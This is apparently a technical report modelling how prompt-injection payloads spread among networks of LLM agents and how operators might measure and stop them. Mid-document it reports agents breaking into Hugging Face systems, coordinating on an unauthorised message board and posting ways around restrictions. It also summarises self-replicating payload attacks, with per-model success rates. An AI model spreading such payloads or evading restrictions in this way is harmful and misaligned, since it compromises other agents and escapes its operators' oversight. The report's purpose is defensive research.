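In an SIRS model, an extra infection can prevent later ones. Suppose agent A is infected and can reach agent C only through agent B. An outsider infects B, which recovers without infecting C and becomes immune. If A recovers before B's immunity ends, C stays uninfected. Without the outsider, A might have infected B later, and B might have infected C. So a proof that an infection persists on an isolated hierarchical star doesn't show that it persists when the star's agents have other contacts.

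He and colleagues solve this by relying only on events that outside infections can't undo. For a smaller hub that has just become infected, they look for contacts that lose any immunity within a short interval, receive the payload from the hub soon afterwards, and don't recover for a long time. An earlier infection from outside makes no difference, because the contact doesn't recover and is still infected at the end of the interval. These events depend only on chance inside the structure, so they are independent for structures that share no agents.

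### The jump at ω = 0

With permanent immunity (ω = 0), the threshold is positive for τ > 3. By the theorem, it drops to zero for any ω > 0.

| Loss of immunity | Large-network threshold, 2 < τ ≤ 3 | Large-network threshold, τ > 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate (SIS) | Zero | Zero |
| At any rate ω > 0 (SIRS) | Zero | Zero |
| Never (SIR) | Zero | Positive |

For τ = 3.5 and at least three contacts per agent, the SIR threshold is about λ = 0.18 (calculated here). If immunity lasted a thousand infection periods on average instead of forever, the threshold in an infinitely large network would be zero. The drop is partly due to a change in definition, because the SIR threshold concerns the size of an outbreak and the SIRS threshold concerns how long it survives.

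The jump also depends on letting the network grow without limit while ω stays fixed. However slowly immunity wears off, a large enough network has hubs with so many contacts that some are still infected when the hub becomes susceptible again. The estimate k^(−ω/γ) gives an idea of how large they have to be. For a lone hub to have only a 1% chance of losing the infection during each period of immunity, it needs roughly:

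- 100 contacts if immunity lasts as long as an infection;
- 10,000 contacts if it lasts twice as long;
- 10^20 contacts if it lasts ten times as long.

These figures are this report's own calculations and leave out the effect of λ, which would make them larger. In a network of fixed size, SIRS comes to behave like SIR without a jump as ω approaches zero.

### How much the proof guarantees

The theorem describes what happens as n tends to infinity, and the numbers in its proof are far too weak for forecasts. For a single hub with k neighbours, the proof guarantees activity for

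3·k^(min(ω, λ, 1)/200)

infection periods. With a million neighbours and λ = ω = 1, this is about 3.2 infection periods, and the formula for the probability gives a guarantee of only about 7% (both calculated here).

Even these values only illustrate the formulas, because the proof assumes that k is "sufficiently large", and one step requires k to exceed 10^4,164 (calculated here). The low figure results from the method of proof and is not an estimate of how long an infection would last. For the same hub, the formula of Ferreira and colleagues gives about 1.2 million infection periods, though this is probably too high, for the reason given above.

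The guarantee for a hierarchical star is exp(k^(1/1600)) when λ = ω = 1. For k equal to a million, that is about 2.7 infection periods, which is less than the guarantee for a single hub. It reaches 22,000 infection periods only at k = 10^1,600. The structures used in the proof are also tiny. In a network of n agents, their hubs have n^ε contacts, where ε = δ/(400τ³). For τ = 3.5 and δ = 0.5, n^ε reaches 10 only when the network has 10^34,300 agents (all figures calculated here).

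He and colleagues didn't try to find the best possible exponents, and hierarchical stars probably start to matter in much smaller networks. Even so, simulations could easily have missed them. In a network of a million agents with τ = 3.5 and at least three contacts each, the largest hub typically has about 640 contacts, of which only about three have 100 or more contacts of their own. In a network of a trillion agents, the largest hub would have about 160,000 contacts, of which roughly 660 would have 100 or more. All these figures were calculated for this report.

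## Do vanishing thresholds matter in agent networks of realistic size?

A threshold that vanishes in an infinite network can still be well above zero in a network of tens of thousands of agents. With 40,000 agents, the SIS threshold is probably between a third and a half of the SIR threshold. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty about how quickly operators clean infected agents. The difference between the two thresholds matters more when many agents share one memory store, because a store can have far more contacts than any single agent.

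### What researchers have measured

The best-documented network of agents is Moltbook, the social network where Papadopoulos and colleagues searched for self-spreading posts. Its public record shows who commented on whose posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first 3.5 days of activity, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers the first twelve. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes a much smaller sample of about 380 agents (calculated here from the paper's other figures).

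The average number of contacts depends heavily on what counts as a contact. The first three averages below were calculated here from published totals.

| Study | What counts as a contact | Average contacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Holtz | One agent replied to the other's post or comment | 21 |
| Price and colleagues | One agent commented on the other's post | 15 |
| Price and colleagues | Both agents posted in the same forum | 6,300 |
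| *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* | A connection in the interaction network | 4.2 |

The third figure is so high because most agents posted in one general forum. A payload in a post could reach anyone who reads the forum, including agents that never comment, so counting comments misses some contacts. Counting everyone who posted in the same forum includes many pairs of agents that never read each other's posts. Forecasters have to measure the transmission rate β using the same definition of contact as k, or R0 could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

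None of these studies establishes that the number of contacts follows a power law. Holtz's exponent of 1.70 describes the number of posts and comments per agent, not contacts. Price and colleagues found that the curve for comments per account changes slope at about 580 comments, perhaps because the platform's interface returned at most 100 comments per post, and they chose not to rely on fitted exponents. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, fitted exponents to the number of contacts among 17,417 agents, but describe no test of how well a power law fits. The distribution is very unequal, with the top 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions. But it isn't known whether the degree exponent τ is above 3, which decides whether the SIR threshold would vanish too.

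The links also aren't random, though the threshold theorems assume they are. Hou and Ji compared Moltbook with copies whose links they had shuffled without changing each agent's number of contacts. The real network had more tightly knit groups, and its hubs linked more often to agents with few contacts. The difference in hub links probably matters most under SIRS, where the proof that the threshold vanishes relies on hubs whose neighbours are also hubs.

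### Do the hubs both send and receive?

A hub sustains an SIS infection only if the agents it infects can infect it back. On Moltbook, the agents that commented most actively and those whose posts drew the most attention were mostly different. Price and colleagues found no overlap between the top 20 of each group. One account commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no account received comments from more than 423 accounts.

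At least one account, the one with 423 commenters, was an exception because it had also commented on posts by 401 agents. If the two groups were largely the same agents, the account could act as the centre of a star, but the published figures don't show how much they overlap.

Such overlap was rare across the platform. Price and colleagues found that only about 1% of links were reciprocated, and Holtz found 20%. The difference probably comes from replies within a thread, which Holtz counted and Price and colleagues couldn't see. Even by Holtz's measure, the average agent had only about 2.3 two-way contacts (calculated here).

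These figures may understate how often a payload could return. An agent that comments on a post has probably read it, and the post's author may read the comment without answering, so one comment could carry a payload in either direction. But many comments may be posted without reading anything, since Holtz found that 34% of messages were exact copies of others. An account that pastes the same advertisement everywhere can send a payload but may be impossible to infect.

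Most contacts were also too brief to sustain reinfection. The median account had an observed lifespan of about two and a half minutes, and 46% of accounts posted or commented only once. A hub can't be reinfected by an agent that never returns, so the method that ignores particular links probably suits Moltbook better than the star estimate.

### Shared services as hubs

A shared service can have far more lasting contacts than any agent on Moltbook. Whether it behaves like the hub of a star network depends on who can write to it and how much of it each agent reads.

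A common memory store that every agent reads and writes is the clearest case. If 40,000 agents share one, the star estimate of the SIS threshold is λ = 1/√40,000 = 0.005. At λ = 0.01, operators who tried to stop the infection by cleaning only the store more often would have to clean it more than four times as often as each agent. Under SIR, a store infected once at λ = 0.005 would directly infect about 200 agents, and none could reinfect it. All these figures are calculated here.

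A skill marketplace usually transmits infection in one direction, from its packages to the agents that install them. *AgentWorm* reports that any user can publish a package on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, after an automated malware scan. An infected agent then recommends the package to other agents, which install it. The package doesn't change as more agents become infected, so the marketplace is a reservoir with no return infection. It would become a two-way hub if infected agents could publish or alter packages. Removing the package blocks this route but doesn't clean the agents that have already installed it.

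Agents can both read and write on a message board, but each agent reads only part of it. The estimate 1/√k assumes that transmission along each link stays equally strong as the hub gains contacts. If every agent reads a fixed number of posts per day, a board with twice as many authors gives each author half as many readers. λ then falls as 1/k, so λ²k, which determines how long the infection survives around the hub, also falls. A large board sustains an infection this way only if the infected posts stay prominent, for example because someone pins them.

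Agents can also find a shared service that nobody intended them to use. Wu and colleagues at Tencent summarise two 2026 incidents in which OpenAI agents with separate tasks exchanged information this way. In the first, agents that broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used an unauthorised message board. According to their summary, an investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 participants and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 agents in the attack itself. In the second, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems wrote about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, including answers to tasks and ways around restrictions.

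The accounts of these incidents describe agents exchanging information and coordinating, not text that made agents store and copy it, so the incidents weren't payload epidemics. They still show that a contact network drawn from agents' assigned tasks can miss a hub with more than a thousand users. How the agents found the board is unclear. The possibilities Wu and colleagues list are a hidden channel, common instructions, independent discovery and information on the public web.

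Deployment settings can add or remove such contacts. Wu and colleagues tested both the evaluation tool whose containers shared a default network and another tool, Harbor, which gives each task its own network. In Harbor, one container couldn't read data from another. An operator should therefore test which agents can reach each other before choosing a value for k.

### A network of 40,000 agents

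Suppose 40,000 agents, as in *AgentWorm*'s projection, have fixed two-way contacts. Each agent has at least three contacts, and the degree exponent is τ = 3.5, an illustrative value from the range where only the SIR threshold stays positive as the network grows.

The average agent then has 4.3 contacts. The largest hub typically has about 200, and only about four agents have 100 or more. The star estimate for the largest hub gives an SIS threshold of λ = 1/√200, or about 0.07. The SIR threshold is about 0.18 in an infinite network and 0.21 if no agent has more than 200 contacts (all calculated here).

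The true SIS threshold is probably slightly higher than the star estimate. In *Non-Markovian Infection Spread Dramatically Alters the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Epidemic Threshold in Networks*, Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp (2013) simulated SIS on networks of 1,000 to 64,000 nodes and found thresholds about 1.2 times 1/Λ, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network. That factor would raise the estimate in this example to about 0.085. The SIS threshold would still be lower than the SIR one, as *Epidemic threshold for the SIS model on random networks* (2009) also derives.

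An SIS infection just above its threshold doesn't last long around a hub of this size. The table shows what happens when an operator wipes the largest hub, with the hub and its 200 contacts modeled as a separate star (all values calculated here).

| λ | Contacts infected at the time of the wipe | Chance that the payload dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 13 | 1 in 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.15 | 26 | 1 in 38 |
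| 0.20 | 33 | 1 in 440 |

If each infection lasts a day, the payload would survive around the hub for about a week at λ = 0.10 and for over a month at λ = 0.15. The contacts' own links to other agents would lengthen these times somewhat. Operators would see a small infection that keeps returning, but it would not last for the astronomically long times that the theorems describe for very large networks. Temporary immunity would shorten the payload's survival. If immunity lasts as long as an infection, the hub formula from the previous section gives a survival time of about five days at λ = 0.10.

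The SIS threshold also falls slowly as the network grows. With τ = 3.5, it is proportional to n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many agents. In a network of a billion agents, it would still be about 0.009. Connecting all agents in the 40,000-agent network to one two-way memory store would lower the threshold more than growing the network to a billion agents, to 0.005 (all figures calculated here).

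Cleaning alone could still take a lot of work. *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks* (2019) notes that γ must be at least k times β, where k is the average number of contacts or the square root of the largest number of contacts, whichever is greater. In this example, γ would have to be at least 14 times β.

### Where measured payloads fall

Suppose an infected agent meets each contact at random times, m times on average before it recovers, and transmits the payload with probability p at each meeting. Then λ = p·m. The next table gives the m needed to reach each threshold, using 0.07 for SIS and 0.2 for SIR (calculated here).

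| Payload and target | Success per meeting | Meetings to reach the SIS threshold | Meetings to reach the SIR threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus chain, average infected agent | 50% | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Virus chain, payload outside the system prompt | 17% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Best rewrite against a warned agent | 5% | 1.4 | 4 |
| Direct prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 140 | 400 |

For vulnerable agents, λ is far above both thresholds if operators rarely clean them. *AgentWorm* reports a 40% success rate for Kimi-K2.5 in its tests. At that rate, λ is about 8 if an infected agent meets each contact once per cycle and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. If operators clean 50% per cycle, λ is about 0.6, which is still three times the SIR threshold (calculated here). An outbreak can therefore start under any of the three models.

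λ is near zero for well-warned agents. The 5% in the table covers only the first hop, so λ for continued spread is lower than the table suggests.

For predicting whether an outbreak can start, the choice between SIS and SIR matters only for weak payloads between the two thresholds, such as one that succeeds 5% of the time against agents that meet each contact two or three times before cleaning. Few operators know this number of meetings, m, that precisely. In the Kimi-K2.5 example, changing the assumed cleaning rate moves λ by a factor of about 13, while the two thresholds differ by a factor of three at most. Measuring how long infections last would therefore improve the forecast more than finding the exact threshold would.

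### Payloads on social feeds

Results from direct conversations may not carry over to a public feed, so Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a test on "Clawstagram", a local copy of Moltbook that six agents had filled with posts and comments. In the first phase, a clean agent browsed the site while the newest post contained the payload. If the agent stored the payload in its files, the researchers reset its context and moved the site forward by two hours. The agent then browsed again, and any post it wrote to spread the payload became the starting point for the next agent.

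Some payloads infected the first agent, but none spread to a second, even when agents had an almost empty personality file and the requested action was harmless. The social media setting again made agents less trusting, and the other posts on the site competed for their attention. Infected agents also mixed the payload with the site's usual philosophical themes, which made their posts too vague to infect other agents.

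In a more successful hybrid attack, the agent ran a malicious script that replaced its personality file, so the infection no longer depended on the agent copying text accurately. It spread across one hop in about 60% of trials with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, but failed with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers didn't test further hops. For such an attack, β depends mainly on whether agents will run the script, so the low rates for text on feeds don't apply.

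The simulation may have made spread harder than on the real platform, because agents often recognised the same names when they returned to the site and may have seen little point in repeating a message to them. It also made spread easier, since the payload was always the newest post.

The search of real Moltbook posts up to March 2026 also found nothing that spread very successfully. The closest case was Crustafarianism, a mock religion with an installation command that overwrote an agent's personality file. One account wrote most of the posts, but others continued briefly after it slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing the command, and people who had heard of the joke may have prompted some of the activity.

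Papadopoulos and colleagues selected posts by keywords for explicit spreading, so they could have missed subtler payloads. They also searched only posts, though Price and colleagues counted almost ten comments for every post. Still, both results suggest that in early 2026, text payloads on public feeds were below the threshold under every model. An attacker on such a feed has little need for self-replication, because one account can post directly to everyone.

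### Wipes on a timetable

The standard models assume that an infected agent is equally likely to recover at any moment. Cator, van de Bovenkamp and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on networks with general infection and cure times*, dropped this assumption and found that if transmission attempts come at random times, the mean-field SIS threshold depends only on the average length of an infection. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues add that the endemic level also keeps its usual form, with λ replaced by the average number of attempts per contact during an infection.

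Wiping agents on a timetable shortens the average time they stay infected. Suppose operators wipe each agent once a week, on different days for different agents. An agent infected at a random moment then waits 3.5 days on average for its next wipe. If wipes came at random times averaging one a week, it would wait seven days on average, because the chance of a wipe would not depend on the time since the last one. The timetable doubles the SIS threshold with the same number of wipes (calculated here).

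Wiping all agents at the same time helps even more. Liu, Zhou and Van Mieghem (2019), in *Pulse strategy for suppressing spreading on networks*, studied simultaneous cleanings that each succeed with probability q. Just after a cleaning, fewer infected neighbours remain to reinfect the agents that are now clean. If λ is the transmission rate multiplied by the time between cleanings, the mean-field threshold is

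λ = (1/Λ)·ln[1/(1 − q)].

At q = 0.632, simultaneous cleaning has the same threshold as random cleanings that always succeed, so it needs 36.8% fewer successful cleanings for the same effect. The next table compares the thresholds, as multiples of 1/Λ, when operators attempt to clean each agent equally often. The last column uses the average success rate from *MemSecBench*, and all values for staggered cleaning are this report's own mean-field approximations.

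| Timing of cleaning | Every attempt succeeds | 86.3% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random times | 1 | 0.86 |
| Fixed interval, staggered between agents | 2 | 1.5 |
| Fixed interval, all agents at once | Infection ends at the first cleaning | 2.0 |

The formula leaves out reservoirs and assumes that different agents fail each time. If the same 13.7% of agents always fail because their backups contain the payload, they stay infected and keep reinfecting the others.

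The timing of transmission can matter as much as the timing of recovery. Van Mieghem and van de Bovenkamp ran simulations with random recovery times and varied how regularly infected nodes tried to infect each neighbour. On a square grid, the SIS threshold was 0.41 when the intervals between attempts were random. With the same average interval, it fell to 0.11 when attempts came in bursts and rose to 0.56 when they were more evenly spaced.

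A regular message timetable has this effect only if infection resets it. Suppose a payload makes an agent message each contact exactly ten days after infection, and operators clean agents after one day on average. Only about one infection in 22,000 would last until the first message. If the agent instead keeps its own timetable and sends messages every ten days, an infection lasting one day has about a 10% chance of including one (both calculated here). A payload that spreads immediately after infecting an agent resembles the bursts, which lower the threshold.

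A model can represent more regular recovery times by dividing the infected state into several stages that an agent passes through in turn. *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks* (2025) recommends adding such states because real recovery times seldom follow the exponential distribution that standard models assume.

### Agents that share one model

An exploit can survive exponentially long under SIS only because agents recover independently. A fleet-wide update or wipe can make them all recover at once, and its chance of success doesn't shrink as the fleet grows.

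For the shared assistant that serves 1,000 agents at λ = 0.1, the SIS formula with independent cleaning gives a survival time of 22,000 infection periods, or about 60 years if each infection lasts a day. If the developer also releases a monthly update with a 20% chance of removing the payload from the assistant and every agent at once, the payload would survive for about five months on average (calculated here). This limit would be the same for a million agents, so an exponential survival time is a realistic forecast only if nothing can clean the whole population at once.

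Sharing a model also makes agents susceptible to the same payloads. Suppose payloads succeed in 10% of tests and each infected agent meets five others. If every payload has a 10% chance of success at each meeting, R0 is 0.5 and every outbreak dies out. But if one payload in ten always works against the shared model and the rest never do, that payload has an R0 of 5 (calculated here). Both cases give the same average in tests, so researchers need to report results for each payload separately.

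Using several language models in one fleet reduces this risk only if their weaknesses differ. In the virus chain, payloads developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected them. Even with different weaknesses, if R0 is 5 in a fully susceptible fleet, more than 80% of agents would have to run immune models to bring it below 1 (calculated here).

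## What observations would tell the three models apart?

The most direct test is to clean infected agents, expose them to the same payload again and count how many catch it. Under SIS, they should catch it as easily as agents that were never infected, and under SIR, none of them should. Under SIRS, the result depends on how long ago they were cleaned. A count of infected agents over time is weaker evidence, because different combinations of rates can produce the same curve.

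### What a count of infected agents can show

The early growth rate, g = γ(R0 − 1), is the same in all three models, and it gives R0 only if the recovery rate γ is known. At a growth rate of 0.1 per day, R0 is 1.2 if an infection lasts 2 days, 2 if it lasts 10 days and 6 if it lasts 50 days (calculated here).

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) measures how quickly daily counts narrow down the parameters of a simulated SIR outbreak. Five days of data made the true growth rate over 25 times more probable than before. R0 and the final size were nearly as hard to estimate as the individual rates, and β was the hardest of all. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that noisy data from well before the peak are a poor basis for estimating these parameters.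 Case and colleagues add that milder outbreaks provide less information, so operators of a well-defended fleet may struggle to measure how well their defences work.

If the rates stay constant, data from later in an outbreak can separate the models. Infection levels off under SIS, dies out under SIR, and can fall and return under SIRS. But if the rates change, an SIS outbreak could also fall, for example after a burst of cleaning. A plateau counts against SIR but is compatible with both SIS and SIRS. In *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents*, the share of alarmed agents reached a plateau, so SIRS isn't ruled out even though SIS fit the data better than SIR.

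The steady level of infection isn't enough on its own to identify the model. A steady level of 10% could come from SIS with R0 = 1.11, SIRS with R0 = 2 and immunity lasting four times as long as an infection, or SIRS with R0 = 5 and immunity lasting seven times as long (calculated here).

Kubik, Ivorra and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models*, prove that an error-free infection curve can distinguish SIR from SIRS even over a short period, provided infection hasn't levelled off. The curve can cover just a fraction of infections, even an unknown one, as long as it is constant. Their method uses an equation that relates the infection count to its first and second derivatives. The rate of immunity loss, ω, appears as a separate coefficient in that equation, so a value above zero means that immunity is being lost. Real counts are noisy,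 and the paper leaves that problem to later work. In its example, with R0 = 2.5 and immunity lasting 1,000 infection periods, the SIR and SIRS curves are hard to tell apart for a long time.

Replacing agents can make SIR and SIRS indistinguishable even when the counts have no random error. In a hypothetical SIR fleet, βk is 2 per week, operators clean infected agents at a rate of 0.9 per week and replace agents at 0.1 per week, and the scanner finds every infection. A SIRS fleet with no replacements, βk = 1.9, γ = 0.9 and ω = 0.1 produces the same reported counts if its scanner finds 95% of infections (calculated here from the equations of Kubik and colleagues). Operators can avoid this confusion by recording when each agent starts and stops running.

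### The re-exposure experiment

Relative susceptibility, σ, is the rate at which cleaned agents catch the payload divided by the rate for agents that were never infected, given the same exposure. *Infection, reinfection, and vaccination under suboptimal immune protection* (Gomes, White and Medley, 2004) uses σ for the susceptibility that remains after recovery, where σ = 0 gives SIR and σ = 1 gives SIS.

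To measure how susceptibility to reinfection changes after cleaning, researchers would infect agents, clean them by a stated method and confirm that no copy remains. They would then divide the agents into groups, expose each group again after a different delay, and expose never-infected agents at the same times.

| σ as the delay increases | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1 | SIS |
| Stays at 0 | SIR |
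| Rises from 0 to 1 | SIRS |
| Stays at a value between 0 and 1 | Partial protection |
| Above 1 | Cleaned agents are more susceptible than new ones |

Under SIRS, the average σ after a delay t is 1 − exp(−ωt). If σ reaches 0.5 after 20 sessions, ω is about 0.035 per session (calculated here). The delay should consist of ordinary work, because an idle agent's files don't change.

The last row is possible if, for example, cleaning removes the payload but leaves a note that its sender is trustworthy. *Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections*, a modelling study of human disease, shows how much this could matter. When the relative risk of reinfection was about 0.6, all-or-nothing and leaky vaccines were both 98% effective overall. When it was 2, effectiveness fell to 47% for all-or-nothing vaccines and 29% for leaky ones.

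What we can learn from the experiment depends largely on how the agents are cleaned. If an agent's memory is wiped completely and its language model stays the same, σ should be 1, apart from chance variation. The result is harder to predict when cleaning leaves something behind, for example when an agent deletes selected memories or another agent persuades it to remove the payload.

A poorly chosen comparison group could also distort σ. Suppose half of the agents always catch the payload and half never do. Every cleaned agent would then come from the susceptible half. All of them would catch it again, compared with half of new agents, so σ would appear to be 2 even though cleaning had changed nothing. Researchers can avoid this by copying each agent before its first exposure. The copy does the same ordinary work without being infected, then is exposed to the payload at the same time as the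 cleaned original.

Copies also help to distinguish sudden from gradual loss of immunity. In the exponential version of El Khalifi and Britton's model, each individual's susceptibility rises as 1 − exp(−ωt), which is also how average susceptibility rises under standard SIRS. Exposing each agent once would therefore give the same σ for both models, although their endemic levels are very different. Researchers could make several copies of each cleaned agent and expose them all. If immunity ends suddenly, some agents' copies will all resist, while other agents' copies will catch the payload at the normal rate. If immunity fades gradually, copies of every agent will catch it at a reduced rate.

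The same test matters when σ stays at 0.5. Suppose R0 is 3 and no new agents arrive. If each cleaning is equally likely to leave an agent fully immune or fully susceptible, the infection eventually dies out. If each cleaned agent is half as susceptible as a new one, the infected share settles at about 33% (calculated here). *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* gives a formula for the first case, in which the outbreak infects about 99% of agents at least once before it ends.

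### How many agents are needed?

Papadopoulos and colleagues report that, in the virus chain, agents with the payload in their system prompt infected 55% of the clean agents they met. At that rate, 27.5% of cleaned agents would catch the payload again if σ = 0.5, and 55% would if σ = 1. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level requires about 50 cleaned and 50 never-infected agents, and a 90% chance requires about 65 of each. Testing five delays with 50 agents per group would take 500 re-exposure trials if each delay has its own comparison group. All sample sizes here are this report's own calculations.

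If the first exposure infects only 55% of agents, researchers need to expose about 90 to get 50 infected ones. They should analyse each combination of payload and language model separately, since 55% is an average over several payloads. For a payload that infects only 5% of new agents, the same comparison would take about 900 agents per group. Distinguishing σ = 0.9 from σ = 1 at a 55% infection rate would take about 1,300 per group.

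Proving complete immunity is harder. Even if none of 50 cleaned agents catches the payload, σ could still be about 0.1 (the upper 95% limit). The same result in a test after 30 days is also compatible with a standard SIRS model in which immunity lasts about 270 days on average, so an experiment can support SIR only for the delays it covers.

### Controls for other explanations

**Rewording the payload** helps distinguish waning protection from escape. At each delay after cleaning, researchers expose some cleaned agents to the original payload and others to a reworded version. They also test both versions on never-infected agents. If only the reworded version infects cleaned agents as often as never-infected ones, the payload has escaped their protection. If both versions do, the protection has waned.

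Human studies make a similar comparison between variants. *Reinfection by the SARS-CoV-2 Gamma variant in blood donors in Manaus, Brazil* estimates a higher relative risk of reinfection with Gamma than other studies found for earlier variants. Two of those studies estimated protection from a previous infection at 84% and 80.5%, which correspond to σ values of roughly 0.16 and 0.2.

Running some agents in a sealed environment after cleaning distinguishes relapse from reinfection. These agents run for several sessions without messages, web access or shared documents, so if the payload returns, it must have come from a copy that the cleaning missed. The test should include scheduled tasks and backup restores, since either could bring the payload back.

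**A model swap** isolates the effect of an update. Researchers test cleaned and never-infected agents on both the old and the new model. If the update lowers infection from 55% to 20% in both groups, comparing agents on the same model correctly gives σ = 1, with a lower β after the update. Comparing cleaned agents on the new model with never-infected agents on the old one would give σ = 0.36, which looks like immunity from the earlier infection (calculated here).

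Researchers should also apply the cleaning procedure to some never-infected agents. If their susceptibility changes, the procedure caused it, perhaps by adding or deleting a warning.

### Have researchers re-exposed cleaned agents?

No published agent study discussed in this report appears to have done this experiment. *AgentWorm* exposes some agents repeatedly, but the repeat attempts target agents that resisted, not agents that recovered, and the researchers reset the whole environment before every trial. The paper's assumption that cleaned agents are fully susceptible again is plausible after a complete reset but untested for other cleaning methods.

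Some agents in the virus chain were cured by a partner and wrote themselves a warning, which makes them good candidates for a first experiment. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't appear to have exposed them again. In the *Agent Smith* simulation, agents could lose the infectious image and regain it, but the published curves combine first infections with reinfections, so σ can't be read from them.

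Wu and colleagues at Tencent, whose model doesn't require lasting immunity, say further experiments are needed to study recovery and spread across a full network. The SIR simulations in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) assume that recovered agents can't be reinfected. Each infected agent infects a susceptible neighbour with probability 0.45 per step and recovers with probability 0.1, but the initial extremist agents never recover. Agents still infected at the end receive the strongest exposure to the extremist narrative, so allowing reinfection could change the results.

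### The reinfection threshold

Partial protection introduces another value of R0 to watch. Suppose every agent has already had the infection and been cleaned. One infected agent then infects σ·R0 others, which exceeds 1 if

R0 > 1/σ.

Gomes and colleagues call 1/σ the reinfection threshold. Cleaned agents alone can sustain the infection above this threshold, but otherwise it dies out unless new, unprotected agents keep arriving. They found that infection rises steeply near the threshold and that vaccination stops working above it if it gives only the same level of protection that cleaned agents have.

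Breban and Blower (2005), in *The reinfection threshold does not exist*, showed that the endemic level changes smoothly as R0 passes 1/σ, and that the model's only true epidemic threshold is R0 = 1. Gomes, White and Medley (2005), in *The reinfection threshold*, accepted this mathematical point but defended the threshold's practical importance. If every newcomer has partial protection, 1/σ is a true threshold, because the infection dies out when R0 is below it and persists when R0 is above it.

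The dispute is therefore mostly about the word "threshold". The steepness of the rise depends on how quickly new individuals replace old ones. The table uses σ = 0.25, so the reinfection threshold is R0 = 4. The middle column uses the papers' human turnover, based on a one-month infection and a 70-year life. The last column assumes that an agent runs for about nine times as long as an infection would last if the infected agent were not replaced first. All values are this report's calculations from the papers' equations.

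| R0 | Infected in the long run, human turnover | Infected in the long run, fast agent turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 4 | 3% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 6 | 34% | 44% |

Infection rises more than sixtyfold between R0 = 3 and R0 = 5 with human turnover, but only doubles with fast agent turnover, so operators probably won't see a sudden jump in incident counts as a warning.

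The value 1/σ is still useful for deciding whether a defence can work. To stop an outbreak, the share of agents with partial protection must exceed

(1 − 1/R0)/(1 − σ).

For σ = 0.25, the share of agents that must be protected is 67% at R0 = 2, 89% at R0 = 3 and 100% at R0 = 4. Above that, protecting every agent isn't enough. The strictest written rules in *AgentWorm* reduced β to about 57% of its original value. If cleaned agents kept that level of protection, σ would be 0.57, and protecting every agent would be enough only up to an R0 of about 1.8. At the paper's 5% cleanup rate, R0 is at least 21, so σ would have to be below about 0.05 for protection to be enough. Confirming a value that low would take about 115 re-exposures with no infections, given the 55% first-infection rate (all calculated here).

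Protection that wears off sets a separate limit on the R0 at which vaccination can eliminate an infection. Gomes and colleagues calculate that if a vaccine given at birth protects people for 55 years on average and they live for 70, vaccinating everyone eliminates the infection only if R0 is below about 1.84. For agents that receive a warning only when they start running, the limit is 1 plus the turnover rate divided by ω, the rate at which warnings wear off. If agents run for 90 days on average and warnings last 30, R0 must be below 1.33 for warnings to eliminate the exploit (calculated here). Operators could raise this limit by renewing the warnings.

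### What operators' logs must record

Operators can estimate the rates from ordinary incidents if their logs include exposures that caused no infection as well as those that did.

| Rate | How to estimate it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| β | New infections divided by the total time that susceptible agents spent in contact with infected ones | All contacts, the source of each infection and the payload version |
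| γ | Confirmed cleanings divided by the total time that agents spent infected | When the payload entered the files and when a check found no copy left |
| ω | Losses of immunity divided by the total time that agents spent immune | The cleaning method and date, later exposures and their results, and changes to warnings, filters and models |

For example, 60 infections over 6,000 days of contact give β = 0.01 per day. If operators confirm 40 cleanings over 1,200 infected agent-days, γ is about 0.033 per day and λ is 0.3. With only 40 cleanings, the estimate of γ has a standard error of about 16% (all calculated here).

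The rate at which agents lose immunity, ω, is the hardest to measure, because an agent that has lost its immunity looks the same as one that hasn't until it encounters the exploit again. Operators may therefore need to run tests with a harmless payload in an isolated copy of the fleet. They should also log clean scan results, the backup used for each restoration and any shared documents an agent reads. Without these logs, they could mistake a relapse or an infection from a reservoir for transmission by another agent.

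Recording only the date of detection can badly distort γ. Suppose agents carry a payload for 20 days before anyone notices, and operators clean them 2 days later. Logs that start at detection give an infectious period of 2 days instead of 22. If infections are growing at a rate of 0.05 per day, R0 appears to be 1.1 instead of 2.1 (calculated here). An operator who trusted the lower figure would expect a 10% cut in transmission to stop the outbreak, but stopping it would take a cut of more than half. Dated copies of memory files would show when the payload arrived.
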